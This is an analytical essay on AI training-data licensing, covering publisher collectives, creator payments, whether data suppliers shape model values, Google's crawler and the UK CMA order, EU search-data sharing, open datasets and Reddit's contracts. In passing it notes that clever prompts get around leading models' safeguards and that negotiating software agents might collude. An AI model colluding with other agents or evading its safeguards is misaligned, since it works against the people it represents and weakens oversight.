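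The most ambitious collective grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a technical standard launched in September 2025. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. RSL adds licence terms that software can read. A publisher can offer its pages for free, ask for credit, or charge for each crawler visit or each time a model uses the content in an answer. According to RSL Collective's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025), a site can also allow its content in search results but not in AI answers, and a non-commercial site can ask developers for a contribution in money or in kind.

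The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. To block such crawlers, publishers need companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages to visitors and can turn crawlers away. All three have signed up to use the standard to check crawlers.

A publisher that posts the file can also join the collective, which negotiates for all its members. Joining is free, and the collective will keep a percentage of what it collects. Members can leave in any month, withhold particular content and make their own deals. These freedoms attract publishers but weaken the collective's position, because a developer can reject the blanket licence and make separate deals for the two or three archives it most wants.

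Developers have been slow to take part. No major AI company had committed to honouring the standard by October 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). In November 2026 the group relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective, with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. According to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026), Yahoo, the first licensee, will use the content in an AI search product called Scout. Yahoo was easy to persuade, since it helped to develop the standard and publishes a great deal itself. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which have bought many separate licences, had not joined when the collective launched.

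Yahoo's fee depends on the revenue it earns, which Leeds says leaves room for new companies. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026, Digiday) reports an estimate by Mather Economics, a consultancy for publishers, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. For OpenAI, which had revenue of over $3.5 billion in 2024, 15% would be about $525 million a year, roughly ten times what it reportedly pays News Corp. The estimate comes from an economic model, and no large developer has agreed to anything close to it.

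Danish publishers bargain through a collective that represents almost the entire national news industry, including the public broadcaster, but they have no agreement with OpenAI, which the collective sued in February 2026. The Reuters Institute reports that the collective has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they display. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish news but won't pay for it. By refusing to undercut each other, the publishers took away one of OpenAI's alternatives to a collective deal, but OpenAI still had the articles it had already copied, and no court had yet made it pay for them.

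### Who gets the money

Licensing may give publishers and platforms more power without giving any to writers. Jia and colleagues tried to measure this by recording the buyer, the seller, the kind of data and the price for each of 73 deals, and whether any revenue went to the people who had produced the data. Where a price was a range, they used the lowest figure. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with contributors, and the amount was public for only one of those, HarperCollins's $2,500 a book. The other 15 deals with published prices account for the $677.3 million total. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' share of the known money is almost zero.

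The data is too sparse to be that precise. Five of the six revenue-sharing deals have no published amounts, so creators may have earned more than the total suggests. But two of the six, those of the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with publishers, who may not pass any of it on to their writers. ProRata gives half of its advertising revenue to the publishers whose content an answer used. Four of the 73 entries, including the one for the New York Times and OpenAI, are lawsuits, not deals. The collection also leans towards large, American and English-language agreements.

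The clearest examples come from scholarly publishing. Besides Informa's deal with Microsoft, Jia and colleagues list one for $65 million in 2024 with an undisclosed buyer. The Conversation reported that Taylor & Francis, which Informa owns, had made the Microsoft deal without its authors' knowledge. Academics commonly sign their copyright over to the journal, so the publisher didn't need their consent and they had no way to bargain. Novelists are in a stronger position because they have usually kept these rights, as Meta found.

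Users of social platforms have even less power. By early 2024 Reddit had made $203 million from data licences and paid none of it to the people who wrote the posts. Those users had accepted terms of service that let the site reuse their work, often before anyone was selling text to AI companies. Several other platforms have since rewritten their terms to allow AI training, although the US Federal Trade Commission warned that making such changes quietly could be deceptive.

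Publishers and platforms reply that the money could not reach individuals in any other way. No developer will negotiate with every forum user, and the shares would be tiny. Reddit had 346 million visitors in April 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, so Google's reported $60 million a year would come to 17 cents each. Active writers would get more, since most visitors only read, but most payments might cost more to send than they were worth. Platforms can add that their users get a free service in return. News publishers point out that they pay for the reporting, and Rønde argues that payment protects access to reliable information as well as publishers' income.

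The reply is convincing for a newspaper, whose salaried reporters have already been paid for the work and may depend on the licence for their jobs, but much less so for a journal that doesn't pay its authors. Asking authors for permission can also be practical. Cambridge University Press wrote to about 20,000 authors inviting them to opt in. Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025) describes a service that lets authors claim their books and choose whether to license them for training, retrieval or both. Asking is harder for forum posts because each is worth so little. *Agentic Copyright* proposes that software agents negotiate for individual creators, which would make small contracts cheaper, but it warns that the agents might also collude or work against each other.

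## Two views on who sets a model's values: data suppliers or developers

A data owner might gain influence over a model's values as well as money. On one view, a model picks up its assumptions from its training text, so anyone who owns large, distinctive or scarce text influences its values. On the other, the developer decides which text to use and how much weight to give it, then trains the model's behaviour directly, so suppliers provide text but do not control how it shapes the model. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) accept the starting point of both views in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, writing that pretraining text influences a model's biases and assumptions before anyone trains its behaviour, and that developers can select, filter and reweight that text.

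### Values in the text

Writers rarely state their values outright, but their choice of words often reveals them. One newspaper might call a new law "pension reform" while another calls it "pension cuts". Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, so the model learns which term writers usually choose. It also learns what they treat as normal or scandalous, and what they leave out.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that pretraining shapes a model most. They say a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning then, along with whatever values the text contains, and they call post-training "lipstick on a pig". They point out that users can get around the safeguards of even leading models with clever prompts, and that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards by accident. This suggests that post-training leaves earlier habits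 in place. It is weaker evidence about everyday answers, such as when a pension law takes effect, because people asking such questions aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

### A small archive can dominate a narrow subject

One objection to the suppliers' view is that no single archive is big enough to matter. A hypothetical newspaper with 20 million articles of 800 tokens each would supply 16 billion tokens, or about 0.11% of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. If the developer repeated the archive four times, its share would rise to about 0.4%.

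But the share can be far larger within one subject. Suppose the newspaper is the main one in a small country and an eighth of its text, 2 billion tokens, is about national politics. All the other sources together contain only 1 billion tokens on that subject. The newspaper then supplies two thirds of the training text about the country's politics, although those articles make up 0.013% of the corpus.

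Suppose also that the newspaper writes "pension reform" 90% of the time and "pension cuts" otherwise, while the other sources write "reform" 30% of the time. Across all the text on the subject, "reform" appears 70% of the time. If a model gives "reform" a probability of p, its average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mix of words in its training text. The table shows how that mix depends on the developer's use of the archive.

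| Use of the archive | Share of whole corpus | Share of text on the country's politics | Probability of "reform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Use a random quarter | 0.03% | 33% | 50% |
| Use all of it once | 0.11% | 67% | 70% |
| Repeat it four times | 0.4% | 89% | 83% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the scarcity of other text on a subject matters more than an archive's size. An archive of the same length about American politics would barely change the probabilities, because there is already so much other text on the subject. Similarly, a publisher that owns most of the journals in one branch of dentistry could have a large effect on what a model treats as good practice there, and almost none on anything else.

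Real models also learn from pension debates in other countries, and they can tell sources apart, so a model might favour "reform" mainly when it continues a text that reads like that newspaper. Aydin and colleagues describe a model fresh from pretraining as a "mixture of personas" that can imitate any of the authors it has read. If so, an archive adds a persona to the mixture, but something else has to determine which persona the model uses when it answers a question. Supporters of the second view say that the developer determines this.

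### What developers decide

The developer chooses which row of the table applies, even though the newspaper wrote the articles. The developer can also dilute the newspaper's archive with other text. If a rival newspaper offered another 2 billion tokens on the country's politics and wrote "reform" only 10% of the time, using both archives once would lower the probability from 70% to 46%. This option depends on having a rival source, so it is weakest where text like the supplier's is scarcest.

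The developer also has to notice the problem. Sencar and colleagues warn that selecting and reweighting text is hard when the corpus runs to trillions of tokens. A developer might check how its model describes American presidents but not how it describes pensions in a country of two million people. Sencar and colleagues add that many companies build on models that others have released, and can't see or change the original training text. The first developer has already decided how to select and weight that text.

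Post-training gives the developer a more direct method. The developer can write down how it wants the model to behave, then turn that statement into training data. Anthropic calls its statement for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, includes a much shorter statement in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The filing describes Grok as "truth-seeking", meaning that it should pursue what is objectively true on the basis of evidence, logic and first principles.

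Sencar and colleagues show how developers can turn such a statement into a change in behaviour. Senior scholars first set out principles based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. For example, the model should say where scholars disagree rather than present a contested position as universally accepted. When a question assumes a particular idea of "harm" or "autonomy", the model may point that out. Seven experts then spent about a year putting questions to three models side by side and rating each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only the questions that at least one model had answered unacceptably, and wrote, edited or approved a good answer to each. The researchers could then pair the good answers with the bad ones to train the model to prefer the good ones.

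The experts produced about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 pairs. In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, assessors preferred the model trained on the examples in 51.3% of judgements and a baseline model without them in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made a smaller difference, 28.0% against 20.9%, which could be due to chance. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the 2,800 answers would total 2.8 million tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the imaginary newspaper archive. Supporters of the second view can argue that these few tokens count for more because they show the model how to act as an assistant, while a newspaper article only shows it how a journalist writes.

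The experts also supplied data, and they had a great deal of influence because their role in the project was to decide what a good answer was, and the senior ones helped write the principles. A newspaper does not get such a role just by selling its back issues.

Sencar and colleagues also describe choices that a developer makes before any example answers are written. It can have its model present a range of reasonable views, let users choose the values behind an answer, or train the model on one framework. A developer that wanted a range of views could train its model to mention both "reform" and "cuts", regardless of which was more common in the corpus. After training, the developer can still filter the model's answers or enforce further rules on them.

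I think the best reply for the suppliers' side is that a written statement and a few thousand examples can't cover every subject.

A developer can tell its model to describe laws fairly, but the model still has to judge which description of the pension law is fair, and two thirds of its training text on the subject came from one newspaper. Truth-seeking has the same limit. Evidence and logic help with a disputed election only if the model has some idea of which reports are reliable, and it gets much of that idea from its training text. Developers probably have most control over the subjects they examine closely, and suppliers have most influence over the rest.

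This kind of influence doesn't give a newspaper's owner control over a model's values. Journalists wrote most of the archive for human readers, often before chatbots existed, and the owner can't now tailor it to produce a particular answer. To steer future models openly, the newspaper would have to change what it prints, and its readers would notice.

### When the supplier is also the developer

The social platform X, formerly Twitter, belongs to the same group as the developer of Grok. According to SpaceX, the AI company xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled the companies before and after both deals. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, raising $75 billion (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). But one class of shares carries ten votes each, and according to the filing, Musk's holding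 lets him decide shareholder votes and elect a majority of the board. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (Sharp, 2026) still listed it among SpaceX's businesses in October.

People who post on X allow the company to train its AI models on what they write. ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training* quotes the clause from the terms dated 9 October 2026. The clause also lets X make posts available to other companies, and it treats access to the platform as full payment to users for their posts. X's summary of that month's updates, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), lists no changes to this licence.

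Other developers get much less, because anyone who buys access to posts through X's standard developer agreement must promise not to use them to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". That covers the large general models that compete with Grok. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, dates the ban to 4 June 2025, about ten weeks after xAI bought the platform. She thinks X probably wanted to keep the competitive advantage of the posts for itself, though it could still sell them to chosen partners.

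SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI. The clearest benefit it describes is that Grok can ground its answers in posts as people write them. X also gives Grok an audience. In March 2026, the two services together had about 550 million monthly users, 117 million of whom used Grok's features.

Musk was not satisfied with owning all this text. On 20 June 2025 he complained on X that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retraining Grok on the result. For the training, he also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*).

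xAI does not appear to have announced that it carried out this plan. The nearest public project is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 machine-written articles and has since grown to more than 6 million, according to Lawfare. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many entries were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia and that those that differed often had errors or poor sources. Wikipedia's volunteers supplied most of the words in such entries but had no say in the changes. Grokipedia is a website for readers, however, and its existence doesn't show that Grok trained on it.

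Musk's complaint assumes that the first view is right about text, because he blamed Grok's faults on its training text. His solution relies on the developer's power over that text. In a paper dated two days after his post, Aydin and colleagues propose something similar for a different purpose. They want existing models to rewrite the corpus as the experiences of a single narrator with good values. One of their examples begins, "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". They expect the model that does the rewriting to pass its values on to the model trained on the result.

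If they are right, pretraining text could matter enormously and suppliers could still have little power. A developer could have a model rewrite the newspaper's 2.5 million political articles, keeping every fact but changing "reform" to "cuts" throughout. Suppliers would still have some influence, though, because that model learned what counts as an error from text that other people wrote.

### Where the two views part

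The two sides disagree partly about how much training text shapes a model's values. The example assumed that a model copies the mix of words used on a narrow subject. If models instead carry over broad habits from the rest of the corpus, even a newspaper that supplied two thirds of the text on its country's politics would have little effect. A model could also adopt the newspaper's vocabulary without adopting its judgement of the law.

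They also disagree about whether later training overrides what a model has read. Suppose the developer post-trained the model on general fairness, with no examples about pensions. If the probability of "reform" became 50% whichever row of the table the developer had chosen, the archive would no longer influence that choice of words. If the probability stayed near 70%, the developer would have to find and correct such cases one by one.

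Finally, a supplier's power depends on its contract. Even if a newspaper's text had a strong and lasting effect on a model, the newspaper would not control that effect if the developer could use any fraction of the archive and rewrite the rest. It would have real influence only if the contract limited those choices, or if the contract let it end the deal when it disliked the model's answers and the developer could not easily do without the archive.

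## How concentrated access to data is

Data keeps newcomers out of the AI market only if they can't get it or anything nearly as good. The most detailed public evidence concerns Google, because competition authorities can demand its internal records. For most other companies, there is little evidence beyond announcements and press reports.

### Exclusive contracts

Exclusive licences are rare among the major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, so several developers can buy the best-known archives.

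Exclusive access to a popular archive is expensive. Suppose five developers would each pay $20 million to license a newspaper's archive. A developer that wants sole access must offer more than $100 million, and its rivals can still go to other newspapers. Sole access costs far less if only one or two developers are interested, as might happen with a collection of engineering drawings or of recordings in a minor language. Deals for such collections are less likely to be reported, so exclusivity could be common among them without outsiders noticing.

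Announced deals may also overrepresent non-exclusive licences. A publisher that grants a non-exclusive licence has a reason to announce it, because other developers then learn that the archive is available to license. A developer that has paid for exclusive access has less reason to publicise the deal. If the former Meta dealmaker guessed correctly, there are thousands of private deals in addition to the 99 on Kelly's list.

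Even when a deal is public, the contract usually isn't, though a competition authority could demand it. The evidence so far counts against the claim that a few developers have exclusive access to the famous archives. But until an authority publishes what such contracts contain, the evidence can't show how much other data those developers have exclusive access to.

The data that rivals most clearly can't buy belongs to companies that develop AI models themselves, so no licence is involved. X bars ordinary buyers of its posts from training large general models on them, whereas Reddit ended free access to its posts and then sold access to more than one developer. Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the code-hosting site GitHub, and Google has YouTube and a record of what billions of people search for.

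### Smaller developers and smaller languages

Most known buyers are large American companies or well-funded startups. Newer companies can buy news too. In January 2025, Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, licensed stories in six languages from the news agency Agence France-Presse to ground its chatbot's answers. But Mistral had already raised about €1 billion, so its deal is weak evidence of what a university or a ten-person startup could afford.

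The 73 deals that Jia and colleagues examined lean towards English. That may partly reflect which deals English-speaking researchers can find, but the market also works differently for small languages. A developer that fails to agree with one American newspaper can try a dozen others. In Denmark, the sellers are concentrated as well as the buyers, because a single collective bargains for almost the whole news industry. A developer that fails to agree with it has hardly anywhere else to buy current Danish news. A large developer can decide that Danish is not worth the fee and still have a good English model, but a startup that wants to specialise in Danish has to pay the fee or do without most current Danish news.

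### One crawler for search and AI

Google gets much of its text without a contract. Its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for search results, the Gemini assistant and the development of Google's models. Google Search also uses these pages for AI Overviews, which are summaries above the links, and AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot. A website that blocked Googlebot to avoid the AI uses would also lose its place in the search results.

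Much of the evidence on how this affected publishers comes from the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation paper that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published in January. It describes three controls that Google already offered:

- "Noindex" removed a page from the search results and from the AI features within search.
- "Nosnippet" kept the link in the results and kept the page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it also removed the lines of description that help people decide whether to click.
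- "Google-Extended" kept a site out of the training of future Gemini models and out of grounding for the Gemini assistant, but not out of the AI answers within search.

None of these let a newspaper keep a normal search listing and stay out of AI Overviews. The CMA used Google's own research to estimate how "nosnippet" affects traffic. In that research, showing less detail about a publisher's pages reduced traffic to them by 45%. The figure needs some caution because it predates AI features in search and Google had an interest in showing that publishers benefit from snippets. Google published it in 2019, in a blog post that called for changes to an EU copyright directive.

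In data from 13 news publishers, Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. If the 45% loss applied to all of these referrals, a publisher using "nosnippet" would lose about a sixth of its total. Using it would be worthwhile only if it brought back more visits than that. It might bring back few, since Google could summarise a competitor's article on the same event instead.

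Google also ran a randomised experiment, comparing searches that showed an AI Overview with similar searches where it hid the summary. Clicks to publishers' sites fell when the summary appeared, but the CMA removed the size of the fall from the published paper as confidential. AI Overviews appear on a minority of searches.

The single crawler changes the earlier bargaining example, in which a licence cost 20 and the publisher lost traffic worth 10 by agreeing. That example assumed the publisher would lose nothing by refusing. If it would lose search traffic worth T, the price becomes (V − A + C − T) / 2, or 20 − T/2 with the same numbers.

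| Search traffic lost by refusing | Price of the licence | Publisher's result if it agrees | Publisher's result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 | −40 |

In the last row, the publisher lets Google use its archive for free and loses 10, because it would lose 40 by refusing. Tying the two uses together produces this result without Google having to threaten anyone.

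The arrangement affects other developers as well as publishers. According to data Cloudflare gave the CMA, publishers block rival assistants much more often than they use Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Google's wider AI services. The CMA's explanation is that publishers fear for their search ranking. Google says the setting has no effect on ranking, but several publishers said they were unsure how it worked, and some may not have known about it. Whatever the reason, Google could use pages that other developers could not. OpenAI pointed the CMA to testimony from the US court case over Google Search that the search index is an important input to training Gemini.

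The evidence supports the conclusion that Google's power in search gives it cheaper and fuller access to text for its AI products, but not that Google dominates the market for AI assistants. In October 2025, the regulator formally found that Google has entrenched market power in general search, where it has had more than 90% of the British market for years. That finding covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant.

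### The UK order of June 2026

The October 2025 finding allowed the regulator to impose rules on how Google treats publishers. The CMA's final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) imposed them on 3 June 2026. The rules count anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, including people and companies outside the UK, but they cover only AI answers shown to users in the UK.

Google must let publishers stop pages collected for search from being used to train its generative models or to ground their answers, both within search and in products such as Gemini. It may not rank a site lower for using these controls or punish it in other countries. For grounding within search, publishers must be able to choose by page or by section of a site, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations from AI Overviews while leaving its cinema listings available.

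Training includes fine-tuning, which the CMA had left out of its January proposal. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune a search model on an article that it was not allowed to use for grounding. Google objected that it used the same models to rank pages, so excluding a publisher's work might make them worse at judging that work's relevance. It later told the CMA that it could exclude withheld pages when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers. It could not remove pages already used, and the order doesn't require it to, so a publisher that opts out now will affect only later training.

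Many publishers wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding so that they could sell each use separately. Google replied that this would let them "free-ride" by getting traffic from being quoted while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The regulator did not require separate controls, mainly because it thought they would make the system too complicated. A newspaper may therefore have to allow both training and grounding or refuse both. This is odd, because other developers buy training rights and display rights separately, and Google could resolve its own objection by paying for training.

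Google also resisted letting sites choose page by page, arguing that it would have to visit them constantly to check for changes. The CMA saw no evidence for this, and Google already offers page-by-page settings for other purposes. Google eventually agreed that it could build the control in nine months.

Publishers preferred a remedy that would make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Sites could then block the AI crawler themselves and see from their own records how often each crawler visited. The regulator judged that this would be about as effective as better controls, because Google could still pass pages from its search system to its AI teams, and someone would have to check for that either way. It expected running two full crawlers to cost much more. Google already runs other crawlers, but they are poor evidence against this because they made under 8% of all web crawls in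 May 2025, while Googlebot made about half. Microsoft agreed that separation would be disproportionate, although a trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI both already run separate crawlers.

The order has a gap for material in open datasets. Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use an article from that site if it appears in an open dataset. Publishers said this lets Google get around their opt-outs. The CMA answered that open datasets are available to everyone. That is a sound answer to a complaint about competition, since startups can use the same material, but it doesn't help a publisher that wants to keep its work out of AI altogether.

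Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give readers a way to reach them. The regulator first suggested crediting every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. It dropped the phrase after Google said this could mean showing dozens of sources, some irrelevant or unreliable. It also dropped a demand for statistics on how often the answers are factually correct, because rivals would not have to publish any. Publishers will get figures for how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click, but the figures will combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google argued that the two were merging into one experience and that separate figures would mislead.

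The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a short summary for publishers, gives Google's compliance deadline as 3 December 2026, with three more months for the page-by-page control. Compliance reports are due every six months in the first year.

The order aims to bring the cost of refusing down to zero, which would raise the price in the table above from 0 to 20, but it doesn't make Google pay anyone. Some publishers doubt that the cost will fall to zero. AI Overviews sit at the top of the page, so a site that leaves them gives up the most visible place in the results even if its ordinary ranking stays the same. The CMA accepts the concern and says it will work on measures for "a fair exchange of value" if the controls don't produce one. New licensing deals between Google and British publishers, which the CMA plans to monitor, would be a sign that the controls are working.

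KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, doubted in its comments on the proposals (KGI, 2026) that the wider package of rules would do much for competition in search. Google pays browser companies and phone makers to make it the default search engine, and the rules don't restrict those payments. KGI expects Google to continue to dominate search as long as the payments continue. If so, publishers will still depend on Google for readers, no matter how good their controls over AI become.

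### YouTube and the European investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into the same conduct on 9 December 2025, which also covers YouTube. In its announcement, the Commission said it was concerned that people who upload to YouTube must let Google use their videos for purposes that include training AI models, without being paid and with no option to upload on other terms. It was also concerned that YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the videos.

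YouTube's collection is hard to replace because no other public collection of ordinary speech and moving images is close to its size. YouTube said in April 2025 that people had uploaded more than 20 billion videos, and Google has confirmed that it trains models on some of them.

The barrier is more legal than technical. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*, a 2024 New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. A new company could try the same thing, but it would risk a lawsuit from Google, one of the richest companies in the world. Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators opt in to having outside companies train on their videos, but they have little reason to do so while nobody pays them for it. YouTube still forbids outside companies from copying videos in bulk without permission.

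Google said the investigation risked stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever. That description fits the chatbot market, where several companies have leading models, but it doesn't address the complaint about publishers, who have no comparable alternative to Google for search traffic.

After the British order, Google said it would offer the new controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The Commission then had to decide whether the controls were good enough for Europe. In the summer of 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about them, with answers due on 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, thought the answers might settle that question.

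AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026, later than many other countries, and within three weeks the country's daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In October, while the investigation was still open, five more publishers' groups sent the Commission evidence about the launch. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a fine could reach 10% of Google's annual worldwide revenue. The late launch could be useful evidence, because French sites have recent records of their traffic from before and after it.

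On 8 October 2026, Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let news sites leave its AI features and stay in search, as Britain had. It went further than Britain by also requiring Google to offer news publishers non-discriminatory terms based on the value of their content. The order is interim (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). If it lasts, it will test whether a regulator can work out what an article is worth to an AI answer, which the British regulator has so far avoided doing.

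### Making Google share its search data

Google also has data about its users' behaviour that nobody can collect from the web. Suppose two pages claim to explain a town's recycling rules. People who click on the first soon return to the results and try the second, where they stay. After a few dozen searches Google can tell that the second page is better, but a new search engine that has received the question only twice cannot. The same knowledge helps a chatbot choose the few pages to base its answer on.

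On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest online platforms. The order covers what people typed, which results Google ranked and in what order, which results users saw and which they clicked (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). The data must be anonymous. Google has about 89% of search traffic in Europe, so no rival could build a similar record on its own.

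Rival search engines and AI chatbots that search the web can apply for Google's search data if they meet the Commission's conditions (Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, calls them "eligible" rivals). They will get daily records for five years that place each search in one of the EU's smallest statistical regions, most of which have between 150,000 and 800,000 people. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google may charge a price based on its costs. This matters to small companies because a price based on the data's value could be very high.

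Google had tried to strip out more than 90% of the unique queries. Rivals need the most help with these, because any search engine soon gathers enough data to handle common queries such as "weather". They also carry the greatest privacy risk, because an unusual search can identify the person who made it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with their names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia from her searches for local services and people with her surname.

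Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made a similar argument against the decision. In AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), he said it would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation or users' consent. He also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security. The AOL case shows that the privacy risk is real, though AOL had linked each user's searches together, which made identification much easier. Google also has an interest in keeping the data from competitors, so its word alone is not enough to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

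Google must begin sharing its records with rivals by January 2027, so it is too early to know whether this will help. The records will not include the text of the pages, so a rival could learn that an article in a Lyon newspaper is the best answer to a question but be unable to collect the article because the newspaper blocks its crawler.

### What smaller developers can use instead

A developer without licences can start with Common Crawl for pretraining data. Its archive holds more than 300 billion web pages, and although the raw archive is full of menus, advertisements and duplicates, others have done much of the cleaning. FineWeb, a version that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, is free to download and has about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. A shortage of text can't explain why so few companies train leading models. But nobody has asked the pages' owners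 for permission, so a startup that uses FineWeb depends legally on fair use in the US or a similar rule elsewhere.

Wikipedia's free licence avoids this problem, but the English edition has only about 7 billion tokens, all of them from encyclopedia articles.

Two larger collections contain only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Common Corpus (Langlais et al., 2025) has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. The Common Pile combines 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, government documents and old books. Libraries can add to both. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents 983,004 volumes from Harvard's library, with 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for the project. The scans came from Google, which had been digitising Harvard's books since 2006, so the release gave other developers material that Google had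 held for years.

| Free collection | Tokens | Compared with Llama 3's training data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 100% | No permission from owners |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion | 13% | Little recent news or conversation |
| Harvard's books | 242 billion | 1.6% | Mostly old |
| English Wikipedia | About 7 billion | 0.05% | One kind of writing |

The best direct test of openly licensed text comes from *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, using only text from their collection. The models performed about as well as models of the same size that other groups had trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text. They did well on academic knowledge and programming and worse on some tests of everyday common sense, roughly as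 one would expect from a collection with many scientific papers and few personal blogs.

The researchers compared their models with older ones such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Training methods had improved by 2025, so matching those models may hide a small disadvantage in the data. Their models could not match Qwen3, a newer Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. Part of that gap comes from the amount of computing, but the open collection would have been too small anyway, since the larger of their two training runs already had to repeat text. The experiment shows that open text is enough to train a competent small model, but doesn't establish whether anyone could train a leading one on it.

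Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre tested a less strict rule when they built Apertus, a model released in 2025. They used web pages but removed those from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out. This still left 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the tokens in languages other than English. The larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. This is encouraging for small languages, but the developers also had a public supercomputer with thousands of advanced chips, which was harder to arrange than access to data.

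A developer can also generate training text with another model. About 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic, much of it written by GPT-4. Phi-4 had only 14 billion parameters, yet it beat GPT-4 on some science and mathematics tests. It was much weaker at recalling facts, which its developers attributed partly to its size. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, so most startups can't copy Microsoft's method exactly, but they can use open Chinese models such as Qwen, many of which allow it. Synthetic data thus reduces the need for textbooks and worked examples when the aim is sound reasoning, but it doesn't help with subjects that the model writing the text knows little about.

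All these sources are least useful for grounding. Harvard's books contain no current news, and a Common Crawl archive is usually weeks old by the time a developer has processed it. To get current pages, a small company needs its own crawler, a set of licences or another company's search service, and there are few such services. Microsoft stopped selling raw results from its Bing search engine in August 2025 and directed customers to a product that works within its own AI platform. Brave, a much smaller company with an independent index of the web, still sells access. A startup that can train a decent model on free text may therefore still have to rely on a competitor for current information.

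## Whether data owners gain by withholding access

An owner who refuses to sell hopes the developer will come back with a better offer. This works only if the developer can't get similar material elsewhere and the owner can wait. Reddit is the best public test because it has gradually closed its site to outsiders since 2024 as its first AI contracts approach their end, and because it has to publish its revenue as a listed company.

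### Reddit's first contracts

When Reddit filed to go public in February 2024, it disclosed that in January it had signed data licences worth $203.0 million in total, to be earned over two to three years. According to 404 Media, Reddit also told investors that it would keep selling users' posts to companies that train language models. Google announced its deal with Reddit on the day of the filing. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had put the price at about $60 million a year. If Google's deal was one of the January contracts, it made up about $120 million to $180 million of the total at that price.

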